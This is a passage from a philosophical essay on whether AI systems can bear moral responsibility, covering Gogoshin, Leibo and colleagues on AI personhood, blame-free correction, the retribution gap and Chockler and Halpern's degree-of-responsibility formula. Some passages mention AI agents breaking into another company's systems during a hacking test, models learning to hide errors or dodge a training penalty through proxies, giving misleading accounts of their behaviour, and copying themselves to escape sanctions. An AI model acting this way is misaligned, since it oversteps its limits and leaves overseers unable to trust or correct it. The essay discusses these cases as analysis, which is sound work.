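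The philosopher McGeer (2014) offers a reading of Strawson that would lessen this problem, calling his position "avowedly consequentialist". She finds three mutually supporting strands in his defence of responsibility: a naturalism that resists metaphysical debate about free will, a pragmatism that emphasises everyday practices, and a consequentialism. If she is right, Strawson would accept that practices of holding people responsible are justified partly by their effects. But those practices would still consist of resentment, apology and forgiveness, so a machine would have to take part in such exchanges and not merely be easy to correct. Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü might do better to leave Strawson out and defend the theory of Schlick and Smart on its merits.

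### Influence without desert

A standard objection to that theory is that whether a response influences behaviour is a separate question from whether the agent deserves it. A sharp "no" can stop a dog from stealing food or a toddler from biting his sister, yet neither of them deserves blame. A man who confesses to a murder on his deathbed may deserve blame although it is too late to improve him. Deterring others cannot be what makes him deserve it, because punishing an innocent man would also deter them if everyone believed he was guilty.

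The objection is even stronger for machines, because many of them are very easy to influence. An engineer can change a program's behaviour in a minute, but nobody can change a loan officer's that quickly. If openness to correction made an agent responsible, the program would be more responsible than the loan officer.

A defender of moral influence can give up basic desert, the idea that a person deserves blame just because she did wrong and understood that it was wrong, whatever good the blame might do. Gogoshin notes that theories which justify blame by its effects do not depend on basic desert, and so avoid most of the debate about free will. But they leave one of the questions people ask unanswered. When the woman whom the bank turned down asks whether anyone is to blame, she wants to know whether anyone deserves blame, not whose behaviour a rebuke would improve.

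Manuel Vargas keeps more of the ordinary idea of responsibility in *Building Better Beings* (2013). He justifies the practice of holding people responsible by its effects, but not each individual judgement. A football referee awards a penalty because a player committed a foul. The rule exists to make the game better, but the referee needn't ask whether the penalty will improve the player. In the same way, someone can deserve blame under the norms of a useful practice even if blaming them does no good.

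Vargas also counts only some effects of praise and blame. Philosophers who share his approach, including McGeer, think that praise and blame make people better at recognising moral reasons and acting on them. Scolding gives a dog a motive to leave the food alone, but it doesn't teach the dog anything about property. A toddler is starting to learn such reasons, so parents who speak to him as Davis spoke to his son may help him become responsible. According to Gogoshin, McGeer sees responding to moral reasons as a social skill that people need feedback from others to develop and keep.

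This is the best answer to the objection about dogs and toddlers, but it makes the regulatory view more demanding, because an agent must now be able to respond to moral reasons, or at least to learn to. A machine might meet that requirement, but its defenders would have to show that it does, and showing that engineers can improve its behaviour would not be enough.

### Rule-abiding robots in the moral community

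Gogoshin doubts that human responsibility practices work as Vargas and McGeer hope. An earlier paper, *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (Gogoshin, 2021), draws a conclusion about robots from this doubt. It describes a man who has promised to help a friend move house but stays at a sports bar to see the end of a match. The friend finds out and resents him. The man may learn from the resentment that he now owes an apology, but he already knew why he should keep his promise, and that reason would have held even if the friend had never found out. The resentment adds an unpleasant experience, which gives him a motive to avoid another one.

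If this happens often enough, the man will keep his promises. He may do so out of respect for his friends or out of fear of their anger, and an observer usually cannot tell which. According to Gogoshin, people rarely ask why someone did the right thing. They do ask wrongdoers for their reasons, and wrongdoers tend to make up a justification afterwards. Someone who helps only to impress the bystanders gets the same approval as someone who helps out of kindness, so he too learns to keep helping. Gogoshin writes that in this respect people are "programming one another" to follow rules.

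Gogoshin then uses Strawson's method of working out what a responsible agent is from the practice of holding people responsible. Gogoshin argues that this practice identifies and encourages the capacity to behave reliably in line with moral norms, and that any agent with this capacity is therefore morally responsible. If being a responsible agent makes someone a member of the moral community, as Strawson thought, then a robot that reliably follows moral rules is also a member.

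Gogoshin does not claim that such a robot would act for moral reasons. Acting for moral reasons is moral autonomy, which Gogoshin places at the top of a scale of moral agency, above the threshold for responsibility. If the threshold were set at autonomy, many humans who now count as responsible would no longer qualify. Gogoshin also cites another paper by Strawson, which describes morality at its most basic as the rules a society needs to exist, "a kind of public convenience". A robot that follows the rules provides this convenience just as well as a person does.

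Gogoshin argues that a robot can be responsible for keeping rules even if its makers built them in, because upbringing also builds rules into people, though less firmly, and nobody holds this against them. Susan Wolf argued in 1980 that a person who is incapable of cruelty still deserves praise for her good deeds. Gogoshin also answers the objection that nobody would see any point in blaming a robot, using Angela Smith's distinction between being blameworthy and being someone others ought actively to blame. For example, a friend who has done wrong but is already in despair about it may be blameworthy, even though it would be cruel to tell her so.

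The argument is weakest where it moves from how people judge to what they are judging. People do rely on behaviour because they can't see motives. A doctor relies on a thermometer because she can't see an infection, but she wants to treat the infection. When people learn that a man helped only to be admired, they think less of him. This suggests that his behaviour was their evidence and that his motive mattered to them all along. Motives matter with machines too, since people know something about how machines work. In the later paper, Gogoshin cites the psychologists Crockett, Everett and Pizarro, who say that even if a computer mimicked human moral judgements perfectly, people would know that it had reached them for different reasons.

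The threshold also gives odd results. Gogoshin accepts that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity to keep them, and so are not really responsible, even though others treat them as if they were. By this standard, a swindler who has cheated every client for thirty years would be less responsible than a clerk who once falsified a receipt. A guide dog might count as responsible, because it reliably does what its role requires. But in a later paper, Gogoshin includes animals among those whom nobody can legitimately hold responsible. If that is right, reliably meeting the expectations of a single role isn't enough for responsibility, and most machines have only one.

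Gogoshin leaves it to engineers to determine whether any robot could reliably follow moral norms, though self-driving cars offer some encouragement. Language models can now apply moral rules to new cases, but doing so reliably is harder, especially when a model works for hours on a task with nobody watching.

### Quasi-responsibility and conferred personhood

Gogoshin's argument still requires the robot to have a certain capacity. Bernd Stahl, a researcher in computer ethics, had already made a case in 2006 for ascribing responsibility to computers that required no such capacity. He treated responsibility as a social construct that people ascribe to someone, in a particular social setting, to achieve particular aims. On this view, it matters little whether a computer is an agent or a person, as long as ascribing responsibility to it would achieve those aims. Stahl proposed to call such a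 computer "quasi-responsible".

The prefix "quasi" avoids a good deal of confusion. If the bank lists its appeals agent as quasi-responsible for unfair letters, customers know where to direct complaints and someone on the staff has to look at them. The bank need not pretend that the agent has done anything blameworthy. Judged by its effects, the ascription would be a mistake if managers used it as an excuse. Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü use a stronger term, "functional moral responsibility", which suggests that the agent has a limited degree of real moral responsibility.

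In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto extend this way of thinking from responsibility to personhood. They describe a person as an "addressable bundle of obligations", meaning that others can identify and contact it, and that it and they have obligations to each other. On their view, societies confer these bundles to solve practical problems, and can confer some of the obligations without the others. An AI system might be liable to sanctions, for example, without having a vote.

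The hardest case Leibo and colleagues consider is an AI agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers. Its owner dies, it keeps running, and years later it harms someone. They compare the agent to a ship, whose owners may live abroad or hide behind shell companies. Maritime law therefore lets a claimant sue the ship itself, and a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the claim. Courts might likewise seize an agent's operating funds or "arrest" its software. If the law required agents to register before doing business, courts could also revoke the agent's registration.

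Requiring every AI system to have a human owner who answers for it would be simpler, but Leibo and colleagues doubt that this is enough. Owners can die or disappear, and those who remain may plead that they could not foresee what the system would do. When there is an owner, they borrow an idea from Roman law. A slave owner could give a slave a separate fund to trade with, called the *peculium*, which limited what the owner might have to pay. An AI agent could be required to hold a similar deposit.

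Leibo and colleagues write that sanctions can deter other agents, satisfy people's need for justice, remove a faulty system from use, and reform an agent by giving it corrective feedback. Each of these may fail with software. An agent that owns nothing has nothing to lose, which is why Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue for giving AI systems property rights. An agent might also copy itself and continue under a new name. People can't easily take on a new identity because it is hard to change their bodies and acquaintances, so Leibo and colleagues want to make it similarly hard for machines, through permanent identifiers or money that an agent forfeits if it misbehaves.

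The ship is a good model for compensation but a poor one for reform, because the sanction acts on the ship's owner, who pays to get it back and may then hire a better captain. An agent without an owner would have to change its own conduct in response to the sanction. If it could not, the court could still take its money or switch it off, but would be treating it much as it treats a dangerous building.

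Leibo and colleagues would deny that their proposal misses a deeper kind of responsibility. They judge any distinction by whether it makes a practical difference, and they set consciousness aside because they think it makes none here. They say that if a man's will named an AI system as his executor, it would matter whether the system managed the estate competently and resisted manipulation, but not whether it could form intentions. Yet intentions can matter in practice. If the executor underpaid an heir because it misread a figure, someone could correct the figure, but if it was working to favour her brother, she would have reason to distrust everything else it had done.

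Personhood could have a basis other than usefulness even if we set consciousness aside. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) follow John Rawls in basing it on two capacities, one for a sense of justice and one for a conception of the good. They argue that an AI system could have both without being able to feel anything. They don't believe that current systems have them, and on their account a society couldn't supply the missing capacities by agreeing that it would be convenient.

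### Correction without blame

Many philosophers think that ascribing responsibility to a machine is pointless because praise and blame mean nothing to it. Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü reply that engineers might program an agent so that praise and blame do have meaning for it, as goals and obstacles do. Their main reply, though, is that blame is less important than these philosophers suppose. In their view, the philosophers treat errors as the fault of individuals and overlook the systems in which those individuals work.

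Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü take as their model the high-reliability organisation, which does dangerous work with few accidents. They give examples from aviation, healthcare and nuclear power, although they concede in a footnote that Fukushima is a reminder of how risky the nuclear industry is. Such an organisation accepts that errors will happen, asks its staff to report them and changes its procedures in response. When something goes wrong, people look for what failed before they look for who was at fault. Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü write that punishment "is not a goal in itself", so reprogramming a machine is enough if it makes the system safe.

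Gogoshin takes two examples from the philosopher Bruce Waller. Toyota's early factories punished workers for mistakes, often by firing them. Workers hid small faults until they became large ones, and the company became notorious for badly made cars. It then began to treat workers who reported problems as valuable contributors and to look for causes beyond the individual, and its reputation recovered. Waller says errors in air traffic control fell dramatically after a similar change. Both are before-and-after accounts from an author who wants to abolish moral responsibility altogether, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from dropping blame. It is plausible, though, that frightened people hide their mistakes.

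Machines might do the same for a different reason. If engineers penalise a system during training for every error it reports, they may teach it to stop reporting errors.

But high-reliability organisations learn from equipment failures in much the same way. When a sensor fails in a cockpit, the airline records the failure, looks for the cause and replaces the sensor or changes its design. No one blames the sensor or thinks it was responsible. So the example shows that a machine can belong to an organisation that learns without blame, but not that the machine has any responsibility of its own.

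The people in these organisations also keep much of their responsibility. Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü include accountability among the marks of a high-reliability organisation, and they quote a description of safety culture that still allows for punishment when behaviour is "truly egregious". A pilot who reports that he misread an instrument is not blamed or punished, but he is still answerable, because he has to explain what he did and why. A language-model agent could also write such a report, and it would be useful if it were accurate. But a model can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with what actually led to its behaviour.

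Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü accept that a machine might also behave very badly, so they suggest giving it an equivalent of regret or remorse, perhaps through artificial emotions, to prevent it from repeating its mistakes. The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues designed something like this for armed robots. Their program kept a number representing guilt, which rose when an attack did more damage than the robot had predicted. Once the number passed a threshold, the robot could no longer use certain weapons.

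A mechanism like Arkin's does some of what remorse does. The bank could count how often a human overturned its appeals agent's refusals, and stop the agent from refusing anyone once the count got too high. This would protect later applicants, but remorse also concerns the person who was wronged. Miranda Fricker, quoted by Gogoshin, calls it "a pained moral perception" of the wrong, and it moves people to apologise and put things right. A rising count gives the agent no reason to do anything for the woman it has already refused.

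Gogoshin thinks that robots could apologise and make amends, at least as a performance, and that they might do more than people to repair the damage because they can take on hazardous work. But they cannot feel guilty, and their victims may be unable to forgive them. Dina Babushkina has warned that blaming robots would therefore leave a kind of vacuum. Gogoshin replies that victims often get no satisfaction from human wrongdoers either, for instance when the wrongdoer has an addiction or a mental disorder. Institutions could compensate these victims and hear their complaints in the wrongdoer's place, and could do the same when a robot causes the harm.

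### Responding to an agent or repairing a device

Reprogramming a machine may make it safe without being a way of holding it responsible. Suppose the bank's appeals agent has been refusing people because of their postcode. An engineer could add a line to the wrapper that blocks any letter mentioning a postcode. The company that runs the model could retrain it on thousands of appeals, penalising every unfair letter until such letters became rare. Or a loan officer could explain to the agent why a refusal was unfair, and the agent could apply her explanation to other cases.

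Blocking the letters is plainly a repair. Explaining resembles how people correct one another, because it works by giving the agent a reason, but the correction lasts only if the wrapper stores the conversation. Leibo and colleagues limit their proposal to agents that persist, remember past dealings and adapt. The regulatory view seems to need the same limit, because criticism cannot improve an agent's later behaviour if the agent has forgotten it.

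Retraining is harder to classify. If Gogoshin is right that blame works on people mostly by conditioning them, then a penalty in training and a friend's resentment are the same kind of response. Vargas and McGeer would say that conditioning is at best a means, and that blame has failed if the person learns only to fear being caught.

Cases the penalty never covered can help tell the two outcomes apart. If the model stops relying on postcodes but starts refusing people because of the school they attended, which tracks the same neighbourhoods, it has learned to avoid the penalty. If it stops relying on schools as well, though nobody mentioned them, it has learned something close to the purpose of the rule. This would not prove that it understands unfairness, but it would make the retraining look less like a repair.

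A real case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, during a test of their hacking abilities, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI was changing its own conduct, as an airline does when it grounds a type of aircraft after an accident, and the agents learn nothing from a pause. If OpenAI later trains its models to stay within the limits of a test, it will be correcting the models too, and the question about retraining will arise again.

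Schlick held that the responsible party is whoever the corrective motive has to influence. After an incident like this one, that is usually the developer, because its managers can respond to criticism, lawsuits and lost customers, and they decide how to train the next model. On the regulatory view, the best candidates for responsible machines would be agents that outlive their owners, like the one in the example from Leibo and colleagues, but even they would have to be able to respond to a sanction.

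By 2024, Gogoshin had come to place a similar emphasis on people. In the later paper, Gogoshin assumes that AI systems cannot be responsible in the basic desert sense or as fit targets for attitudes of praise and blame, and collects evidence that blame often regulates people badly. Hanna Pickard found, for example, that blame can hinder recovery from addiction, and that treatment works better when therapists hold patients responsible without blaming them. Gogoshin proposes that everyone with a legitimate stake in an AI system should know what it does and how often it fails, and have a say before anyone deploys it. They would then share responsibility for managing the results.

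Any argument that bases responsibility on usefulness faces a problem. If the usual practices of holding people responsible are worth keeping only because they regulate behaviour, and something else regulates it better, there is a case for replacing them but no obvious case for extending them to machines.

### The wish to see someone punished

People who have suffered a serious wrong often want more than an assurance that it won't happen again. In 2007, the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous military aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. This looks like a war crime, so someone should answer for it. Sparrow thought it unfair to blame the programmers or the commanding officer for a decision they could neither control nor predict. Punishing the aircraft would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. He concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

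John Danaher described the more general problem in 2016 and called it the "retribution gap". People have a strong urge to punish whoever has wronged them, and the public expects the law to deal with it. When a robot causes harm, there may be nobody who deserves punishment. Danaher feared that people would then look for scapegoats or lose trust in the law.

Gogoshin dismisses the worry for robots because revenge is a morally suspect part of human practice and feeds cycles of violence. The 2024 paper adds two replies from other philosophers. Steven Kraaijeveld argues that the intuitions behind retribution are unreliable, so it matters less if they go unsatisfied. Peter Königs points out that the law can impose sanctions to improve future safety, and that these may satisfy the public anyway. Gogoshin is not sure that Kraaijeveld's reply meets Danaher's concern. This doubt is reasonable, because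 Danaher is partly predicting what people will do, and they may do it even if their intuitions are unreliable.

Someone could try to fill the gap by punishing the machine. Leibo and colleagues mention the human need for justice as one purpose that sanctions on AI systems might serve. The court that hanged the dog in Leiden may have served that need too. If good effects are enough to justify a practice, then a public ceremony in which officials destroy a robot could be justified by its effect on the audience, even if the robot had worked exactly as its makers intended. This is the objection about influence and desert again, except that here the practice regulates the victims' behaviour. Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü would surely reject such a ceremony because it would make nobody safer, but if it did calm people down, they would need a reason beyond usefulness to reject it.

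Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü do consider the idea that punishment compensates for harm, but they answer, in effect, that the problem of many hands usually leaves no one person to punish. This explains why a victim may not get the punishment she wants, but it doesn't show that she is wrong to want it. Organisations that work without blame also depend on the consent of their members, who give up the satisfaction of punishing colleagues in return for protection when they make mistakes themselves. The woman whom the bank turned down never agreed to this. She may not want anyone punished, but she could reasonably want a person at the bank to admit that the refusal was wrong, and a lower error rate next year would not give her that.

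## What the degrees of responsibility measure

Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü say that functional responsibility comes in degrees, so someone who doubts that a machine could ever deserve punishment might still allow that it bears a little responsibility. They think how much a machine should have depends on its agency, autonomy and intelligence, and on what people use it for. A search engine raises fairly simple moral concerns. A program that trades stocks should follow the norms of trading, which include not cheating one person to make money for another. A highly autonomous machine whose actions matter greatly to people needs more advanced ethical abilities. But they give no scale, so readers can't work out from the paper how much more responsibility the trading program has than the search engine.

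A machine's responsibility has been compared to responsibility in a hierarchical organisation, where the leaders have more of it, and of a more complex kind, than the staff at the bottom. This comparison is about the size of a job. A hospital director answers for far more than a porter does, but a porter who steals a patient's watch is just as blameworthy as a director who steals one. If machines belong at the bottom of such a hierarchy, it follows that they have small jobs, but not that they have a small amount of whatever makes the porter blameworthy.

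Apart from the size of a job, a "degree of responsibility" could mean at least four things. It could mean how developed an agent's capacities are, as when a father says his daughter is becoming more responsible. It could mean an agent's share in an outcome, as when an inquiry finds a contractor mostly responsible for a bridge's collapse. It could mean how much blame an agent deserves, which may be very little even if its share was large. Or it could mean how many senses of "responsible" apply to the agent.

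Listing the senses in which a machine is responsible identifies the kinds of responsibility it has, but counting them doesn't measure how responsible it is. The bank's appeals agent arguably satisfies all five of the senses that Davis calls factual, since it causes refusals, does some of its work well, has power over applicants, and holds a position with tasks attached. But a good sprinkler satisfies three of the nine senses, since it puts out fires, does so reliably, and has that as its task, and nobody would call it one-third responsible. Davis's passer-by, who lets a child drown, holds no office and doesn't have rescue as her task, yet she is fully to blame.

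### Scales of capacity

Several writers have sorted machines by what they can do. In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen place machines on two dimensions, autonomy and sensitivity to values. Autonomy is how much a machine does without direct human control, and sensitivity to values is how well it detects and responds to what matters morally in a situation. Machines that are low on both have what they call operational morality. A gun with a childproof catch is an example, because its designers thought about children but the gun itself detects nothing. An agent high on both, as most adults are, would have full moral agency.

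Wallach and Allen call the large area in between functional morality, and it covers very different machines. An aircraft's autopilot acts with a lot of autonomy, but it is sensitive to passengers' welfare only because it stays within limits its designers chose. A program that advises doctors on ethical questions may be quite sensitive to values but do nothing on its own. We can't rank one machine above the other overall without deciding how much autonomy is worth how much sensitivity. Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü's list of agency, autonomy, intelligence and application has the same problem, with more items to weigh against one another.

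In 2006, the philosopher James Moor distinguished four kinds of ethical agent. An ethical-impact agent is any machine whose work has ethical consequences, such as the robot jockeys that replaced young boys in camel races in Qatar. An implicit ethical agent, such as a safe autopilot, has built-in safeguards against bad results. An explicit ethical agent works out what is ethical, for example by estimating the utility of its options. A full ethical agent, such as an average adult, can also make ethical judgements and justify them reasonably well.

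A machine can move up Moor's list without acquiring any responsibility, so the list is not a scale of responsibility. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that some writers on artificial moral agents borrow the word "agent" from software engineering, where questions of responsibility and rights do not arise, and he introduces Moor's four kinds as an example.

Hellström, in *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots* (2012), wanted a measure to separate simple devices from complex ones. An autonomous agent is commonly defined as one that senses its surroundings and acts on them over time in pursuit of its own agenda. A thermostat meets this definition, and Hellström thinks a landmine should count as fully autonomous. He therefore proposed "autonomous power", the amount and level of actions, interactions and decisions an agent can perform on its own. A landmine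 has very little because it has only one action, one trigger and one rule.

The three schemes place a thermostat, a trading bot and a current language-model agent roughly as follows:

| Scheme | Home thermostat | Stock-trading bot | Language-model agent with email and payment tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallach and Allen | Operational morality: its maker chose a safe maximum temperature | Functional morality, near the autopilot: high autonomy, hardly any sensitivity to values | Functional morality: considerable autonomy, and some ability to apply values to new cases |
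| Moor | Ethical-impact agent, or implicit if it has a safety cut-off | Ethical-impact agent, or implicit if its makers blocked manipulative trades | Explicit ethical agent, and possibly full, depending on how one reads the definition |
| Hellström | Very low autonomous power: one sensor, one switch, one rule | Moderate: acts fast and alone, but can only buy, sell and cancel | High: can write to people, search records, run programs and spend money |

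The language-model agent is hard to place on Moor's list. It can judge that a refusal was unfair and give a reasonable justification, which is nearly all that his definition of a full ethical agent requires. But Moor also notes that people usually credit humans with consciousness, intentionality and free will, and many readers would take "full" to include these. When he was writing, no machine came close to meeting even the definition, so it hardly mattered whether a full ethical agent also needed these traits.

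Autonomous power has a different weakness, because it depends partly on an agent's circumstances. The bank can raise or lower its agent's autonomous power by connecting it to the payment system or disconnecting it, without changing the language model. Similarly, a general who retires loses most of his power to act, but he is no less capable of being responsible for what he does.

Hellström's claim is about psychology. He says that people's tendency to assign moral responsibility to a robot increases with its autonomous power, which fits some early experiments on blaming robots. He adds that this tendency may not be justified and that other features also affect it. Most people would probably say that a cruise missile has no moral responsibility, although it has more autonomous power than most weapons. He suggests they might think differently if the missile talked to its commander on the way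 and proposed a new target because of something it had seen on the ground.

### A share in the outcome

Capacity scales describe an agent before it has done anything, so they don't measure how much the bank's AI system contributed to a particular mistake. Suppose the bank pays a large invoice only if at least two of three reviewers approve it. The reviewers are two employees, Ana and Ben, and an AI system. All three approve an invoice that turns out to be fake. On the simplest test of causation, none of them caused the payment, because the bank would still have paid if any one of them had refused.

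The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), offer a measure that avoids this result. They ask how far the actual situation was from one in which the agent's choice would have settled the matter. An agent's degree of responsibility for an outcome is

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on this agent. If the agent was not a cause of the outcome at all, its degree is 0.

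When the vote is 3–0, Ana couldn't have stopped the payment by changing only her own vote. But if Ben had refused, the vote would have been 2–1, and Ana could have stopped the payment by refusing too. One change is enough to make her vote decisive, so k is 1 and her degree of responsibility is 1/2. Ben and the AI system also have a degree of 1/2. If Ben had refused, Ana and the AI system would each have had a degree of 1, since either could have stopped the payment by refusing too, and Ben would have had 0. In larger votes the degrees can be very small. If 1,001 people vote unanimously for a candidate, each has a degree of 1/501.

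The degrees add up to 1½ in the 3–0 vote and to 2 in the 2–1 vote, so one agent can have more responsibility without another having less. Adding a machine can still change people's degrees, despite the apparent fit with Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü's claim that a machine's responsibility takes nothing away from anyone else's. Suppose that before the bank bought the AI system, Ana and Ben both had to approve every payment. Each then had a degree of 1 for any fake invoice that they let through. Under the new majority rule, each has a degree of 1/2 when all three approve, although Ana and Ben have done the same thing as before. If the bank had required all three to approve, Ana and Ben would each have kept a degree of 1.

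Low degrees of responsibility can be good news for engineers. If any one of three components can keep a system working, and all three are running, each has a degree of 1/3 for the system's success, so the system would survive the loss of any two. Low degrees are less reassuring when the outcome is a harm such as a fake payment, because they mean that no single person could have prevented it.

The result also depends on how one describes the situation. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, explains that the measure uses a causal model, a set of variables with equations that specify how each depends on the others. There is not always one correct model, which he regards as an advantage because people can then argue about which model fits the facts. The calculation for the bank assumed that the three reviewers voted independently. Suppose instead that the votes are the same,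 but Ana and Ben always copy the AI system. If the system had refused, they would have refused too, so the payment depended on the system alone and its degree rises to 1. Ana's degree is still 1/2, because the other two votes would have carried the payment without hers.

Chockler and Halpern admit that their measure leaves out some of what people care about. The only voter in a 1–0 election has a degree of responsibility of 1, and so does each of the hundred voters on the winning side of a 100–99 election, although each of the hundred might reasonably say that others voted the same way. American tort law also departs from the measure in some cases, since under a standard principle one wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink just because another also caused the injury. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure.

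That name would also suit non-human causes better. In Halpern's example, either lightning or an arsonist's dropped match can start a forest fire. If both occur and either would have been enough, the formula gives each 1/2. If the wood is so wet that the fire needs both, each gets 1, but nobody concludes that the lightning was fully responsible in the sense that would make it fair to blame.

### From a share to blame

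Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which takes account of what the agent believed before acting. It is the agent's expected degree of responsibility, calculated by multiplying the degree of responsibility in each situation the agent thought possible by the probability the agent gave to that situation, then adding the results.

Suppose that Ana thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the invoice was fake. If it was fake, she put the chance that both other reviewers would approve it at 60 per cent, the chance that exactly one would at 30 per cent, and the chance that neither would at 10 per cent. Her degree of blame for approving it comes from four possibilities:

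| Situation that Ana thought possible | Probability | Her degree of responsibility for a fake payment | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake, and both others approve | 0.06 | 1/2 | 0.03 |
| Fake, and one other approves | 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Fake, and neither other approves | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Genuine | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

Ana's total degree of blame is 0.06. Suppose the AI system had put the chance of a fake at 50 per cent, with the same expectations about the other two reviewers, and approved the invoice anyway. Its degree of blame would be 0.30, five times Ana's. The calculation can also use the beliefs that someone should have had. Suppose the bank had sent Ana a warning about this supplier that morning, and she didn't read it but would have put the chance of a fake at 80 per cent if she had. Her degree of blame relative to those beliefs would be 0.48.

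The formula treats Ana and the AI system the same way. Its only input from either is a set of probabilities, and the system's fraud estimate provides these whether or not it amounts to a belief. The figure of 0.30 therefore measures how much blame the system would get if it were a fit target of blame and nothing else made a difference, but it doesn't establish that the system is a fit target.

In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, a child pokes at a gun's trigger out of curiosity, and the shot kills his father. They say the child's degree of responsibility is 1, because his father would have lived if the child had left the gun alone, but his degree of blame may well be 0, because he had no idea what would happen. This seems right. But suppose a four-year-old has learned from cartoons that pulling a trigger kills people, is certain that it will work, and pulls it in a tantrum. Her degree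 of blame is then 1, the same as a hired killer's. The formula includes what she believed about guns but not how little she understands about death or how poorly a four-year-old can control her temper.

Chockler and Halpern say that they deliberately left intentions and alternative actions out of their definitions, and that moral questions need both. In their example, President Truman was partly responsible and partly to blame for the deaths from the atomic bombs in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Whether his decision was morally reprehensible also depends on what else he could have done and what would have happened if he had. They hope that their definitions may help to clarify such questions, but they do not claim to settle them.

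### Is there a minimum?

A critic can object that an agent might have to pass some minimum before it has any moral responsibility, and that degrees would begin only there. Water at 60 degrees is hotter than water at 20 degrees, but it isn't partly boiling. Similarly, a trading bot has more autonomy than a thermostat, and a language-model agent is more sensitive to values than either, yet all three might have no moral responsibility. If this threshold objection is right, the fact that capacities come in degrees doesn't show that a machine with some of them has some responsibility.

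Defenders of partial responsibility often point to children. Hellström adopts the philosopher Peter Asaro's idea that responsibility runs on a continuum from none to full, and that people already treat children this way. A seven-year-old who deliberately breaks a friend's toy is partly to blame. Her parents will expect an apology, but they won't hold it against her as they would against an adult. Blame therefore comes in degrees, but it doesn't follow that anything able to learn and respond to people has some degree of responsibility. A newborn baby learns quickly and responds to people, yet it isn't responsible for anything. A child must therefore reach some minimum level of development before she is even partly responsible.

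Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü could answer that nobody can say exactly where the minimum for responsibility lies. A child doesn't become responsible on a particular day, and in the unclear years it is natural to call her partly responsible. Societies that need a definite line choose one. In England, a child under ten cannot be guilty of a crime, however well she understood what she was doing. A society might draw a line for machines too, and on the pragmatic approach that would be reasonable. But even a vague minimum rules some cases out. It may be unclear whether a three-year-old is responsible for hitting his brother, but a three-week-old clearly isn't. Being able to draw a legal line for machines also doesn't show that any existing machine is near it.

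A machine's mix of abilities may also be unlike that of a child at any age. A seven-year-old usually has the same abilities as an adult, but less of each. She understands some moral reasons, cares about her friend on most days, and can control herself for a while. A language model may explain the point of a promise better than many adults can, yet have nothing that counts as caring whether anyone keeps one. If so, one can't find its degree of responsibility by asking what age of child it resembles. Hellström suggests that people may come to see robots as they often see child soldiers, whose unusual psychological and moral development is one reason for treating them as victims more than perpetrators. The comparison suits a robot with an unusual history, but a child soldier's upbringing partly excuses him for something that would otherwise be his fault, and critics of machine responsibility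 doubt that a robot has any fault to excuse.

A child's responsibility is limited partly in its range. A ten-year-old may be responsible for teasing a classmate but not for signing a contract that she can't understand. A machine might likewise be responsible for only a few kinds of conduct. This is probably the most attractive reading of "limited" for a payment system, which handles only payments, though the system would still have to meet the minimum for responsibility in handling them.

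#### Responding to reasons

Philosophers have spent more effort on whether people are responsible than on how responsible they are. On John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's influential theory, an agent is responsible only if she acts from a process that can recognise reasons, including some moral ones, and react to them. Justin Coates and Philip Swenson (2013), in *Reasons-Responsiveness and Degrees of Responsibility*, extended the theory to cover degrees of responsibility. On their account, a person is more responsible, other things being equal, if a smaller change in circumstances would have led her to recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise and act on it.

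Suppose Ana and Ben both approved a fake invoice. Ana would have refused it if the address had been slightly wrong. Ben, who was drowsy from a new medicine, would have refused it only if someone had telephoned to warn him. Ana was much closer to catching the fraud, so on this account she is more responsible than Ben for letting it through.

Engineers could run a version of this test more thoroughly on the AI system than anyone could on Ana. They could show it the same invoice a thousand times with slightly different clues and record when it refused. This might give a useful measure of how sensitive the system is. But a spam filter can also classify an email differently when a few words change, and few people would call it responsible for losing a message. Coates and Swenson's account measures how well an agent responds to reasons, so before applying it to a machine, we need to know that the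 machine responds to reasons and not just to patterns. It is a separate question which mental capacities that requires.

Dana Nelkin (2016), in *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness*, argued that even a person's blameworthiness depends on more than her degree of responsiveness. It also depends on how hard it would have been for her to do the right thing and how much she would have had to sacrifice. Suppose Ana and Ben both discover that their manager sent the fake invoice, and neither reports him. Ana has another job lined up, while Ben would lose the income that supports his children. Both understand why they should report the manager and could do so, but Ben is less blameworthy for keeping quiet.

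Nelkin's point makes it harder to argue that machines have only a little responsibility. The AI system doesn't get tired, support children or worry about its manager. A long and confusing invoice may be difficult for it, but this difficulty seems closer to a lack of skill than to effort or sacrifice. So if the system deserved blame at all, it would lack some of the excuses that reduce the blame people deserve, such as having something to lose. Its limited capacities might still count in its favour, but one can't assume that an agent just past the minimum for responsibility would always deserve only a little blame.

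### Moral agents without responsibility

People may want to say that a trading bot acts badly even if it falls below the minimum for responsibility. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, allow for this by separating whether an agent's actions are good or evil from whether the agent is responsible for them. On their view, something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. They call this "mind-less morality".

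On this account, whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction, the set of features an observer chooses to consider. At a given level, an agent is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. It is interactive if it changes its state in response to a stimulus, autonomous if it can also change its state without one, and adaptable if it can change the rules by which its state changes. An ordinary thermostat only reacts to the temperature, so it is only interactive. A thermostat with a timer that learns when a family gets up may have all three properties, as may a trading bot that revises its strategy overnight.

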